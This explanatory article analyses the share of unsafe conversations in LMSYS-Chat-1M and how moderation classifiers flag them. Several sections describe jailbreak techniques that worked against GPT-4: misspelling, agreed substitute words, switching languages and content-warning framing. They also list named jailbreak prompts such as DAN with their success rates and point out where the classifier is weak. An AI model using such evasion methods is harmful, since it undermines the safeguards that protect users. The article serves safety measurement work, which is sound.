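# LMSYS-Chat-1M and the share of real chatbot conversations flagged as unsafe

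## How the conversations were collected and how moderation software flags text

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a public dataset of one million conversations that people held with 25 language models between April and August 2023. A moderation classifier flagged 54,427 of them, about 5%, as unsafe, mostly for sexual content. Some of the flagged answers came from GPT-4 and Claude, whose developers had trained them to refuse requests for such content.

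Companies normally keep their users' chatbot conversations private, so outsiders need another source of data to study what people ask chatbots and how often the exchanges turn harmful. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) attributed the lack of public data to the cost of hosting models, commercial secrecy, and the difficulty of getting people to chat with open models that were worse than the commercial ones. The researchers, a group called LMSYS from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities, ran their own chatbot site and published the conversations they collected.

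### The website

The site grew out of a demo of Vicuna, a chatbot that LMSYS released on 30 March 2023. LMSYS had made Vicuna for about $300 by further training Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. In late April the group added Chatbot Arena, a free website where visitors compare models. During the collection period, visitors could chat with a single model, chat side by side with two models they chose, or start a "battle" between two anonymous models that the site picked at random.

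In a battle, as *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the user typed a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and then either continued the conversation or voted for the better answer. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote. The votes fed a public leaderboard based on Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and the leaderboard gave people a reason to come back. The site logged everything, but at launch LMSYS published only the votes, because it expected the conversations to raise "concerns such as privacy and toxicity". It released a million of the conversations in September 2023.

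The site was free to use, required no registration and did not pay its users. Visitors had to accept terms of use, which LMSYS treats as consent to publication. The terms in a later copy of the site's code, LMSYS's *gradio web server*, forbid illegal, harmful, violent, racist or sexual use and reserve the right to distribute the dialogues. That copy links to the September 2023 paper, so it is newer than the conversations, and users in April may have accepted different wording.

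Vicuna was the default among the 25 models, and its 13-billion-parameter version accounts for 490,712 conversations, nearly half the dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4 has 7,304 and Anthropic's Claude-2 has 2,241, together less than 1%. So most of the million conversations are with small open models from early 2023, and most of the users were hobbyists and researchers trying them out. When LMSYS launched Vicuna, it warned that it had not done enough to make the model safe.

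To compensate, the Vicuna demo screened user messages with the OpenAI moderation API, the same software that later produced the 5% figure (LMSYS, *Vicuna*, 2023). It is unclear how long this filter ran or on which models. In the later copy of the code, the site replaces a flagged user message with a fixed notice before the model receives it. The check also takes the model's name as an input, which would allow the site to screen messages for only some models. The released conversations include thousands of flagged user messages, so the filter probably did not cover everything. Where it did run, it would have lowered the flagged share.

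### What the dataset holds

Zheng and colleagues counted 210,479 users, treating each distinct IP address as one user. A family sharing a router therefore counts as one user, and someone who chats from home and from work counts as two. Language-detection software found 154 languages. English was the most common, followed by Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. For comparison, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness has 338,704 conversations from 143 people, all in one language.

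The average conversation lasted 2.0 turns, or about four messages. A turn usually means one message from either the user or the model, but Zheng and colleagues must have counted a prompt and its answer as one turn. The same table lists an earlier Chatbot Arena dataset at an average of 1.2 turns, and any conversation with a reply has at least two messages.

Each record holds a conversation ID, the model's name, the full text, the detected language, and the moderation API's output for every message. The records include no votes. None of the five fields identifies the user, so a researcher cannot tell from them whether a hundred flagged conversations came from a hundred people or from one. LMSYS also left duplicates in the dataset. Users did not have to register, so little prevented a script from submitting prompts in bulk. When Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations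 into 20 topics, at least two topics contained many near-copies of a template.

LMSYS tried to remove conversations containing personally identifiable information, though it says only that it made its best effort. It kept unsafe conversations whole so that researchers could study them. A phone number doesn't help a safety researcher, and publishing it could hurt its owner. But without the unsafe conversations, the dataset would be useless for finding out how often models go wrong, or how. It would also lack jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer that its safety training would have it refuse. One user of the site jailbroke GPT-4 by telling it to open its answers with a content warning. Because of the removals, the million conversations are a selection from a larger log, and the 5% flagged as unsafe is a share of that selection.

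### How the moderation API works

Developers can send text to OpenAI's free moderation API, which returns scores and a verdict on whether the text is flagged. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023) explains how Markov, Zhang and colleagues built it at OpenAI.

"A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World" starts by defining undesired content. It uses five categories, three of which are graded by severity, including a grade for text that touches on the subject but is acceptable.

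| Category | Undesired | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Sexual content involving minors; sexual acts that could be illegal in real life; other erotic content | Medical or sex-education material |
| Hate | Threats or calls for violence against a group; derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | Neutral mention of a group; quoting a hateful statement in order to comment on it |
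| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats or support for violence | Neutral depiction of violence in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic description of self-harm, or support for it | No separate grade |
| Harassment | Content that could torment or annoy real people, or make harassment likelier | No separate grade |

The classifier makes eight predictions about any text, one for each of the five categories and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and extremely graphic violence.

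The five categories used in the 2023 count of flagged conversations don't include advice on committing crimes. A request for help with a scam therefore falls outside them unless it also contains something violent, sexual or hateful. OpenAI has since added an "illicit" category, with "how to shoplift" as the example, and its current guide lists 13 categories.

Models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's production traffic, probably because those datasets draw heavily on short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer ones. So Markov and colleagues took examples from the production traffic of consenting customers, masked personal information, and had annotators label the text according to detailed written instructions. Auditors then checked samples of the labels.

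The trouble is that undesired text is rare. In a random sample of the traffic, annotators gave an undesired label to only 3.4% of texts, and the self-harm label to 0.09%. An annotator could read a thousand texts and meet one case of self-harm. (It is tempting to set that 3.4% beside the 5% from LMSYS. But the OpenAI number counts single texts that people labelled, and the LMSYS number counts whole conversations that software flagged.)

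Markov and colleagues got round the rarity with active learning, a method in which the current version of a model helps to choose what people label next. It works in rounds:

1. The model scores a large batch of unlabelled production traffic.
2. The team picks some texts at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. Annotators label the chosen texts.
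4. The team trains the model again on the enlarged set, and the next round starts.

They tested active learning against random sampling over three rounds, scoring 500,000 texts and choosing about 2,000 in each. About 40% of the texts that active learning chose fit at least one undesired label. For hateful threats, the rarest category, the yield was 22 times that of random sampling.

The team also used synthetic text. Before the first round, it had GPT-3 write examples, such as a teenager's forum post about a friend who cuts herself, for categories that public datasets hardly covered. Later, where several rounds of active learning had still found too few undesired examples, it gave a language model the ones it had, asked for similar text, and sent the results for labelling. Early versions of the classifier also rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To correct this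 bias, the team added synthetic insults built from a template, some aimed at groups of people and some at objects such as a black blanket, to teach the model that neither an insult nor the mention of a group is hateful on its own.

The classifier is a small GPT-style model whose last layer is replaced with eight small networks, one per prediction. Each network produces a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's guide defines this score as confidence that the text contains content of a given category, so a 0.9 for violence doesn't measure how severe the violence is. The API also returns a yes or no for each category and an overall yes or no called "flagged". A conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M counts as flagged if the API flagged at least one message, from either the user or the model.

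These labels depend on the content of the text, and the writer's intent is not an input. Markov and colleagues note that their scheme labels "I will kill you" as violence, though the same sentence might bother nobody in a piece of fiction. A novelist's murder scene can therefore get the same flag as a real threat. The acceptable grades for medical text and quotation help somewhat, but only if the text includes that context.

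OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a flagged answer does not necessarily mean that a jailbreak succeeded.

The classifier also misses some unsafe text. Markov and colleagues found it weak on misspellings and on words with spaces between the letters, both of which users might try to get past a filter. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier on such text. This limitation matters for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains conversations in 154 languages.

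### Precision and recall

Precision and recall describe these errors. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 messages deserve a flag, and that a classifier flags 40 messages, of which 30 deserve it. Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserve the flag, which here is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of messages deserving a flag that the classifier flags, which here is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The classifier has wrongly flagged 10 messages and missed 20 that deserved a flag.

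In this example the classifier flags 4% of messages when 5% deserve it. The quantities hang together like this:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

With a flagged share of 4%, precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.60, the true share is 4% × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 5%. Low precision raises the flagged share relative to the true share, and low recall lowers it. The flagged share alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

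Accuracy also varies by category. Markov and colleagues measured it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On their public test data, the classifier scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.81 for self-harm, 0.80 for hate, 0.74 for violence and 0.62 for harassment. A flag for sexual content is therefore better evidence than a flag for harassment, at least on text like this test data.

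Rates per turn and per conversation differ too, because one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, so longer conversations are more likely to be flagged. If the API wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and these errors were independent, it would flag about 4% of harmless conversations with four messages and 18% of those with twenty.

Finally, OpenAI keeps upgrading the classifier behind the API, and it tells developers who rely on the scores that they may have to recalibrate. Zheng and colleagues (2023) built a test for moderation models from messages that version 005 had failed to flag. They used version 006, which OpenAI introduced on 25 August 2023, to check models' answers to a set of jailbreak prompts. They do not say which version produced the tags in the released dataset.

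## The 2023 count of flagged conversations and jailbreaks

Zheng and colleagues counted 54,427 flagged conversations out of one million, or 5.4%, which they report as 5%. They counted a conversation as flagged if at least one message, from either the user or the chatbot, was flagged.

*RealHarm* (2025), a study of real failures of deployed chatbots, still uses this rule. The rule makes sense for a company that wants to find every conversation worth reviewing. But it is a crude measure of how much unsafe content there is, because one insult in a long chat about tax counts as much as a whole evening of explicit role-play.

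### The categories

| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of flagged conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62.4% | 3.4% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 38.9% | 2.1% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17.5% | 0.9% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The category counts add up to 69,088, or 127% of the flagged conversations, because one conversation can belong to several categories. A single message describing a violent sex scene can get two labels, and in a longer conversation the user's insult and the model's later answer may each add one. There are 14,661 more labels than flagged conversations, so at most about 27% of those conversations have more than one label.

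Most of the 5% is sexual content, which includes any text meant to arouse, even a love scene between two adult characters. Hi-Network's *Nearly 10% of people ask AI chatbots for explicit content* (2023), a news article about the dataset, compares some of the published examples to "mass-market erotic fiction sold in bookstores". The comparison fits some of them, but one of the published examples sexualizes a 17-year-old character. The published count doesn't separate such text from erotica about adults, although the API scores it separately. The count therefore doesn't show how many of the 33,968 conversations are legal and ordinary.

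People asked for erotica on other sites too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people ask ChatGPT to write, classed over a quarter of fiction prompts as sexually explicit and described that figure as a likely underestimate.

If erotica is not considered a safety problem, 20,459 conversations, or 2.0% of the dataset, remain with only non-sexual flags. Harassment is the largest remaining category and the one on which the classifier did worst in OpenAI's own tests. However, Zheng and colleagues expected the dataset to contain more harmful content than the API had found, because they had seen the API miss a good deal.

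### The topic clusters

Zheng and colleagues also sorted prompts by topic, without using the moderation API. They drew 100,000 English conversations at random, extracted the users' prompts, including follow-ups, and dropped any shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. A language model turned each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then used these numbers to group the prompts into 20 clusters, and GPT-4 summarized the topic of the 100 prompts closest to each cluster's center.

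Five of the clusters were about coding and software, and they held most of the questions. Zheng and colleagues called three others unsafe. According to Hi-Network, one covers requests for erotic stories, another sexual fantasies and role-play, and the third "discussing toxic behavior across different identities". Sumability's *Study Finds 10% of Real-World Chatbot Conversations Focus on Erotic Topics*, a short summary of the news coverage, puts the three at 5.71%, 3.91% and 2.66% of the sample. Together they made up 12.3%.

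Some of the gap between the clusters and the API count probably comes from text that the API missed, but these figures can't show how much, so they don't establish that it missed more than half of the unsafe conversations. The clusters contain prompts, so a role-play with thirty user messages can add thirty to the total, while the API count treats it as one conversation. Dropping very short prompts such as "hi" raises the share of everything else. K-means also puts every prompt in a cluster, however badly it fits, so a tame romance may well land among the erotic stories.

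Press reports confused people, conversations and prompts. In their headlines, Hi-Network reported that nearly 10% of people ask for explicit content, and Sumability reported 10% of conversations. Both figures appear to be the sum of the first two clusters, which is 9.6% of prompts, and one persistent user can write hundreds of prompts.

Scripts can also inflate a topic, and Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had submitted the templated prompts in some clusters. Since the inflated topics could as easily be harmless as unsafe, it is unclear whether this raised or lowered the unsafe share. Twenty clusters are also too few to show rare subjects. The API flagged self-harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and none of the three unsafe clusters is about it.

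### Attempts and successes by model

Zheng and colleagues reported flags separately for seven of the 25 models and presented them as a count of jailbreaks. They call a conversation an "attempt" if the API flagged any user message, and a "success" if it flagged any of the model's answers. The percentages here are shares of each model's conversations.

| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Successes |
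|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 (3.2%) | 13,463 (2.7%) |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 (4.9%) | 2,112 (3.4%) |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 (22.8%) | 6,721 (21.6%) |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 (2.8%) | 53 (0.2%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 (2.3%) | 94 (1.2%) |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 (5.0%) | 109 (1.5%) |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 (3.5%) | 18 (0.8%) |

A user who plainly asks for an erotic story counts as having made an "attempt", even without trying to trick the model. Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford, and Vicuna had no safety training to get past, so a "success" with either one just meant that it wrote the story the user had asked for.

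Real jailbreaks can go uncounted. Zheng and colleagues list six techniques they found in conversations with GPT-4, including misspelling sensitive words, agreeing on a harmless substitute for them, and using another language. These techniques disguise the request. A disguise that gets past GPT-4 may also get past the moderation API, which is weak on misspellings and on languages other than English. The conversation then does not count as a jailbreak attempt.

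If the model's answer to a disguised request is explicit enough, the API may flag the answer instead of the request. The conversation then counts as a success but not as an attempt, so dividing successes by attempts does not give the share of jailbreaks that worked. For GPT-4 the division gives 109 ÷ 368, or 30%, but an unknown number of the 109 may not be among the 368.

Flagged answers can also be refusals, and this may be the case for Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta had trained for safety and which has only 53 successes. The most common category among the successes is sexual content for the other six models, but for Llama-2 it is harassment, with 25 conversations to 18 for sexual content. (The category counts for Llama-2 add up to 46, so at least seven of its successes have no listed category. Zheng and colleagues don't explain this.) Llama-2's chat models refused requests very readily. When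 Zheng and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version to classify harmful messages, it refused nearly every time. Some of the 53 answers could be refusals that lectured the user and named what they had asked for.

Even so, one difference in the table is too large for loose definitions to explain. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat are the same size and received flagged messages from users at about the same rate, 3.2% and 2.8%, but the API flagged Vicuna's answers in 2.7% of conversations and Llama-2's in 0.2%. Users seem to have asked both models for similar things, and Llama-2 mostly didn't provide them.

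The counts for the commercial models are much smaller, and a few people could have produced a large part of them. Zheng and colleagues print excerpts from three conversations in which a user got past GPT-4's safeguards. The excerpts share character types, and two share whole phrases, so they look like the work of one person. The dataset does not identify users, so it is impossible to tell how many of GPT-4's 109 successful jailbreaks came from that person.

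### How far one model moves the total

Vicuna-33B is the outlier. The API flagged a user message in 22.8% of its conversations, seven times the rate for Vicuna-13B. Vicuna-33B accounts for 3.1% of the dataset. If the flags in the different tables come from the same run of the API, it also accounts for at least 18% of the conversations flagged as sexual.

People who wanted erotica may have chosen Vicuna-33B because visitors could pick their model and it was the larger of the two Vicunas. Alternatively, a small number of users may have sent many prompts. Vicuna-33B had about 6,000 more attempts than the 1,000 or so it would have had at Vicuna-13B's rate. Sixty of the site's 210,479 users could account for that difference with a hundred conversations each.

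Repeated prompting by individual users also appears in other chat data. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which examines later prompts on the same site, found that many duplicates came from the same user on the same day. Outlook Respawn's *Study Finds AI Fiction is Dominated by Power Users* (2026) reports that in a collection of over 500,000 ChatGPT conversations, the top 2% of users produced more than 80% of the fiction chats. One of those users generated thousands of variations on a single fan-fiction prompt. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened with Vicuna-33B, but Zheng and colleagues left duplicates in their jailbreak counts.

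It is possible to work out roughly what the 5% would be without this model. The published figures do not include the number of flagged conversations for Vicuna-33B, but they do set limits on it. If every success was also an attempt, the number is 7,083. If no conversation was both, it is 7,083 + 6,721 = 13,804. Taking the model out leaves 968,889 conversations, so the flagged share of the rest is one of these or something in between:

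- (54,427 − 7,083) ÷ 968,889 = 4.9%
- (54,427 − 13,804) ÷ 968,889 = 4.2%

The answer is probably close to 4.9%, because a model without safety training will usually respond to an explicit request with explicit content, so the same conversation counts as both an attempt and a success. The subtraction also assumes that the total and the jailbreak counts are based on the same tags, but Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they are.

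So a model with about one in thirty of the conversations raises the flagged share by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. That is a large effect for one model, though most of the 5% would remain without it. Vicuna-13B, with nearly half of the dataset, probably lowers the flagged share. The same calculation puts the share without it between 4.9% and 7.6%. If the site had made another model its default, the flagged share could easily have been a point or two higher or lower, with no change in what people wanted from chatbots.

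### The test with 50 jailbreak conversations

The counts by model come from different users with different prompts, so Zheng and colleagues also tested models on the same conversations. They took the "top 5" jailbreak attempts from the conversations with each of ten representative models and gave the resulting 50 conversations to six models. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak if version 006 of the moderation API flagged it.

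Llama-2-13B-chat had the lowest rate, giving flagged answers to 16% of the conversations, followed by Claude-2 at 18%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 each gave flagged answers to 34%. The two models without safety training had much higher rates, at 66% for an updated Vicuna-13B and 74% for Alpaca-13B.

With 50 conversations, each one counts for two percentage points, so Llama-2's lead over Claude-2 is a single answer, 8 against 9. If the 50 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 8% to 29% for Llama-2, 22% to 48% for GPT-4, and 60% to 84% for Alpaca. A sample of this size is enough to separate Alpaca from the models with safety training, but not to rank Llama-2, Claude-2 and GPT-4 with confidence.

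The sample was also not random. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they chose the top five attempts. If they picked attempts that had already worked, then any model that was both a source of attempts and a subject of the test was tested on its own past failures, which would make it look less safe. Several of the 50 may also be variants of one trick by one user, in which case the margins of error should be even wider.

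The selection is also why GPT-4 failed 34% of the time in the test, although only 1.5% of its conversations on the site had a flagged answer. The test measures how often a model failed against some of the strongest jailbreak attempts in the collection, and few users wrote anything like them. Hi-Network accurately reported that GPT-4 "gets broken a third of the time on the challenges", but that figure doesn't apply to its conversations in general.

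The API used for scoring had no category for advice on committing crimes, so a model that calmly explained how to run a scam would probably have passed the test, while one that wrote a sex scene would have failed. A low score therefore means that the model produced little sexual, hateful or violent text in response to jailbreak prompts. The test did not measure whether its answers could have helped someone cause harm.

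Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the scores describe only how they behaved in mid-2023. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo and Castro Fernandez, 2025) examined more than two million real conversations from chatbots and jailbreaking communities. It found that users' attacks had stayed about as toxic over time, while the models' answers had become less toxic. Jailbreak attempts were also not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, which fits the fairly simple tricks that worked on GPT-4 in 2023.

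Large differences between models remain. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, tried multi-step attacks on newer systems for its *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026). The most resistant system gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time and the most permissive one about two thirds of the time. Anthropic's model resisted nearly all of the attacks, while Google's Gemini gave way to 62%. The audit used different attacks from the 50 tried in 2023 and a different scoring method, so its results cannot be used to judge whether any given company has improved.

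## Later checks on the 5% figure, 2023 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the moderation API had missed a lot of harmful content, but they tested this on 110 hand-picked messages, so they couldn't estimate how much. A month after the dataset's release, researchers made the first estimate by reading messages themselves.

### Hand labels from the Vicuna demo, October 2023

In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 first messages that people had sent to the Vicuna demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023 as toxic or not. To save time, they first ran Perspective, another toxicity classifier, and counted messages with very low scores as harmless without reading them. Four researchers read the rest. From a trial on 720 messages, they estimated that this would miss one out of 48 toxic messages.

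The ToxicChat researchers labelled 7.10% of the messages as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaks. Against these labels, the OpenAI moderation API had a precision of 84.3%, so its flags were usually right, but a recall of only 11.7%, so it missed almost nine in ten toxic messages. It caught 10.5% of the jailbreaks. Detection is difficult partly because many such prompts contain no toxic words. The researchers' blog post, *ToxicChat* (2023), gives the example of a user who politely asks for an IQ ranking of races.

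With a precision and a recall in hand, it is tempting to correct the 5% figure:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall = 5.4% × 0.843 ÷ 0.117 = 39%

This figure is far too high. Even if each of the four messages in an average conversation had an independent 7.1% chance of being toxic, only 26% of such conversations would contain a toxic message.

The formula works only if all three numbers describe the same texts, judged by the same standard. The precision and recall here are for users' first messages, while the 5.4% counts whole conversations, including the models' answers. The API's recall is probably higher on whole conversations, because an explicit story is easier to recognize than a polite request for one. Lin and colleagues also used a broader definition of toxicity that includes jailbreak prompts, for which the API has no category. Their sample covers two weeks of English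 messages to one demo. OpenAI may also have changed the API between their test and the tagging of the full dataset.

The demo's own filter, which used the same API, may also have made the recall look worse. If the filter was running in those two weeks and the logs left out what it blocked, the researchers tested the API mostly on messages it had already let through. Based on their figures, the API flagged only about 1% of the sample (calculated as 7.1% × 0.117 ÷ 0.843).

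### WildChat, May 2024

In *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published about a million conversations from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to release the logs. They ran the moderation API on this data and on 1,000 random examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| | User turns flagged | Model turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
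| LMSYS-Chat-1M sample | 3.08% | 4.12% |

The flagged share of user messages was about twice as high on WildChat as on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The LMSYS figure, 3.08%, is rough because it represents only about 60 flagged messages.

These are rates per turn, and comparing them with the rate per conversation shows that flags cluster. An average conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M has two user messages and two answers. If flags fell independently at the sampled rates, the share of such conversations with at least one flag would be:

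1 − (1 − 0.0308)² × (1 − 0.0412)² = 14%

The 2023 count was 5.4%. Many conversations are shorter than average, but even if every one had consisted of a single message and a single answer, independent flags would have marked 7% of them. So flags pile up in the same conversations, as one would expect when a user asks for an erotic story, gets it and then asks for the next chapter. (Zhao and colleagues tagged the sample themselves, perhaps with a newer version of the API, which could account for some of the gap.)

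Zhao and colleagues also ran a second classifier, the open-source Detoxify, on WildChat, and it flagged 8.12% of user turns. At least one of the two classifiers flagged 10.46% of turns, and both flagged 3.73%, so Detoxify also flagged about 62% of the turns that the API flagged. The researchers looked at examples that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic. If all the flags were right, the API caught at most 58% of the toxic user turns.

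WildChat includes scrambled IP addresses, so researchers can estimate how many people used a given jailbreak, which isn't possible with LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of texts circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted how often the seven most prominent ones appeared, and treated a jailbreak as successful if either classifier flagged the model's answer.

| Jailbreak prompt | Uses | Users | Success |
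|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71% |

The 211 users of Narotica sent it more than 18 times each on average. Do Anything Now (DAN) had the most users and the lowest success rate, perhaps because OpenAI trained its models against it. The measure may also undercount DAN's successes, because a DAN prompt can set up an unrestricted persona without asking for anything explicit, and the model may first reply with a harmless greeting.

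### Repeated prompts

LMSYS-Chat-1M also contains many repeated prompts. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) found "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" almost 1,000 times. They started with 777,000 English conversations and kept 295,000 after removing those that looked automated, because the first message either appeared more than three times or shared its first or last 25 characters with other messages. *FactBench* (2024), a test of factual accuracy built from the same dataset, also reports users who sent thousands of identical prompts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found similar repetition in WildChat, where one template appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations.

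Schneider and colleagues also read 500 conversations in which the API had given at least one message a score of 0.25 or higher. They disagreed with the API on 8% of them, including one in which a programmer had asked how to "remove these children", meaning elements of a web page. A score of 0.25 isn't the same as a flag, so the 8% isn't a direct measure of the API's precision, but it fits the earlier finding that most of what the API picks out is at least toxic by its own definitions. The API's misses look worse than its false alarms. For example, it gave a score of 0 to a request for a graphic sexual story about a 13-year-old.

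In most of the conversations they read, the user had either asked for the toxic content or provoked it. Models rarely produced it unprompted.

### Requests for toxic content and abuse of the chatbot

Zeng, Hasan and He published the most detailed check, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, in September 2026. They used the moderation tags that LMSYS had released with the dataset's 777,453 English conversations, which contain 1,498,473 user messages. The moderation API had flagged 3.65% of the user messages. It had tagged 2.58% of all user messages as sexual and 1.10% as harassment or hate. It had flagged 4.03% of first messages and 3.25% of later ones.

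The rate for first messages helps explain the impossible 39%. The API flagged about 1% of first messages in the early April sample, but 4.03% in the English part of the full dataset. Either users' first messages became much more toxic after mid-April 2023, or the API's recall on the full dataset was well above 11.7%, or both. If 7.1% of first messages in the full dataset were toxic and precision was still 84.3%, recall would have been about 48%.

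Zeng and colleagues mainly wanted to know how often users mistreat the chatbot itself. The API can detect an insulting message, but it does not distinguish a user who insults the model from one who asks the model to write an insult. So they wrote a list of text patterns for eight kinds of hostile or coercive message, including second-person insults, threats and typical jailbreak phrases. They then had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge samples of the messages that the patterns or the API's harassment and hate tags had picked out, and scaled the totals down accordingly:

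| What picked out the message | Messages | Share confirmed in the sample | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| API's harassment and hate tags only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |

The 44,999 messages are 3.00% of all user messages, and the 13,470 estimated real cases are 0.90%. Open abuse is rarer, because about half of the confirmed pattern matches were jailbreaks, other pressure on the model, or demands for sexual content.

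By these numbers, about 13% of the user messages that the API tagged as harassment or hate were aimed at the chatbot. The others were mostly requests for toxic content. Many users sent a template asking the model to speak as a member of some group and say something toxic, and others asked for racist stories or jokes. Harassment was the second-largest category in the 2023 count, so it matters that most of these users were asking for something nasty about somebody else rather than expressing anger.

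The 0.90% figure is uncertain. A human author re-labelled 107 of the items Claude had judged and mostly agreed with it, but the check did not cover the jailbreak patterns. The author also read 29 messages that neither method had picked out and found four cases of mistreatment, so the true rate may be a good deal higher.

Repetition inflates the counts here too. Of the flagged messages, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier one. The jailbreak patterns matched 6,403 messages but only 2,199 distinct texts, and one DAN template accounted for 191 of the matches. So the number of jailbreak messages is clearly a poor guide to how many people tried to jailbreak a model, or how many different ways they found. Harmless prompts repeat as well, and the 2024 cleanup by Schneider and colleagues removed 62% of all the English conversations. Without duplicates, the 5% flagged share could therefore be lower,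 higher or about the same.

### Why some models have more flags

Zeng and colleagues compared 24 models that each had at least 2,000 English conversations. The share of conversations in which the API tagged a user message as harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude-1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. One possible explanation is that bad answers provoke people.

To test this, the researchers separated first messages, which users write before the model has answered, from later ones. The tagged share of first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, a factor of about 36. For later messages it ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%, a factor of less than 7. Duplicate prompts explain some of the spread in first messages, but the factor was still about 15 without them. Most of the difference between models therefore existed before the models had answered.

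So the models seem to differ mainly in the users they attract. People who want toxic content may go to a model known for providing it, or the same people may write different prompts for different models. The data can't separate these explanations, partly because the released records don't mark the anonymous battles, in which users could not choose a model. Self-selection would also fit Vicuna-33B's high flagged share, though most of those flags were for sexual content and this comparison covers only harassment and hate.

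### Shared conversations from newer chatbots

All the data so far come from sites that researchers ran. In *SHARECHAT* (December 2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues instead collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links. The moderation API flagged 2.9% of user turns and 3.2% of the models' turns, both a little below the rates in the LMSYS sample.

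The average hides large differences between platforms. The API flagged 1.8% of Perplexity's answers and 6.3% of Grok's. The ranking also depends on the classifier. Grok had the highest rate for answers according to the API, but Claude did according to Detoxify, at 6.4%, about twice the API's figure for Claude. (There were only 946 Claude conversations, so its rates are less certain.)

*sharetrawl* (2026), a dataset that extends ShareChat, had grown to 244,484 conversations from nine platforms by September 2026. A cheap AI model screened the conversations, and a stronger one scored those that looked suspicious. This process flagged 6.15% of conversations, from 2.28% on Perplexity to 10.37% on Grok.

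The 6.15% does not confirm the 5%, because the two figures measure mostly different things. About 84% of the flagged conversations in sharetrawl are labeled as misinformation, a category that the 2023 count did not include. Only 13% are labeled as sexual content, compared with 62% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Without the misinformation category, the sharetrawl figure might have been much lower.

They also ran several classifiers on individual messages. Detoxify flagged 1.69% of the same two million messages, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.80%. OpenAI's current API, which had processed only part of the collection, flagged 2.79%.

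The gap can be much wider when one classifier has a category the others lack. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API flagged 2% of a set of annotated therapy dialogues, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which is largely what therapists provide.

### Are the users typical?

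Zheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that results from a site for comparing language models, used mostly by hobbyists and researchers, might not hold for everyday chatbot users. Zeng and colleagues give the same warning about their own rates.

It is less clear whether this raises or lowers the 5% figure. People testing a model may try a jailbreak out of curiosity, and a free site without registration will attract people whose requests ChatGPT refuses. But hobbyists also send plenty of coding questions and riddles, which lower the flagged share. WildChat, which was not a comparison site, had a higher flagged share of user messages, but it was also free and needed no account, so it may have attracted some of the same people. Conversations from share links have a different bias, because users publish what they find impressive or funny and probably don't share their erotica.

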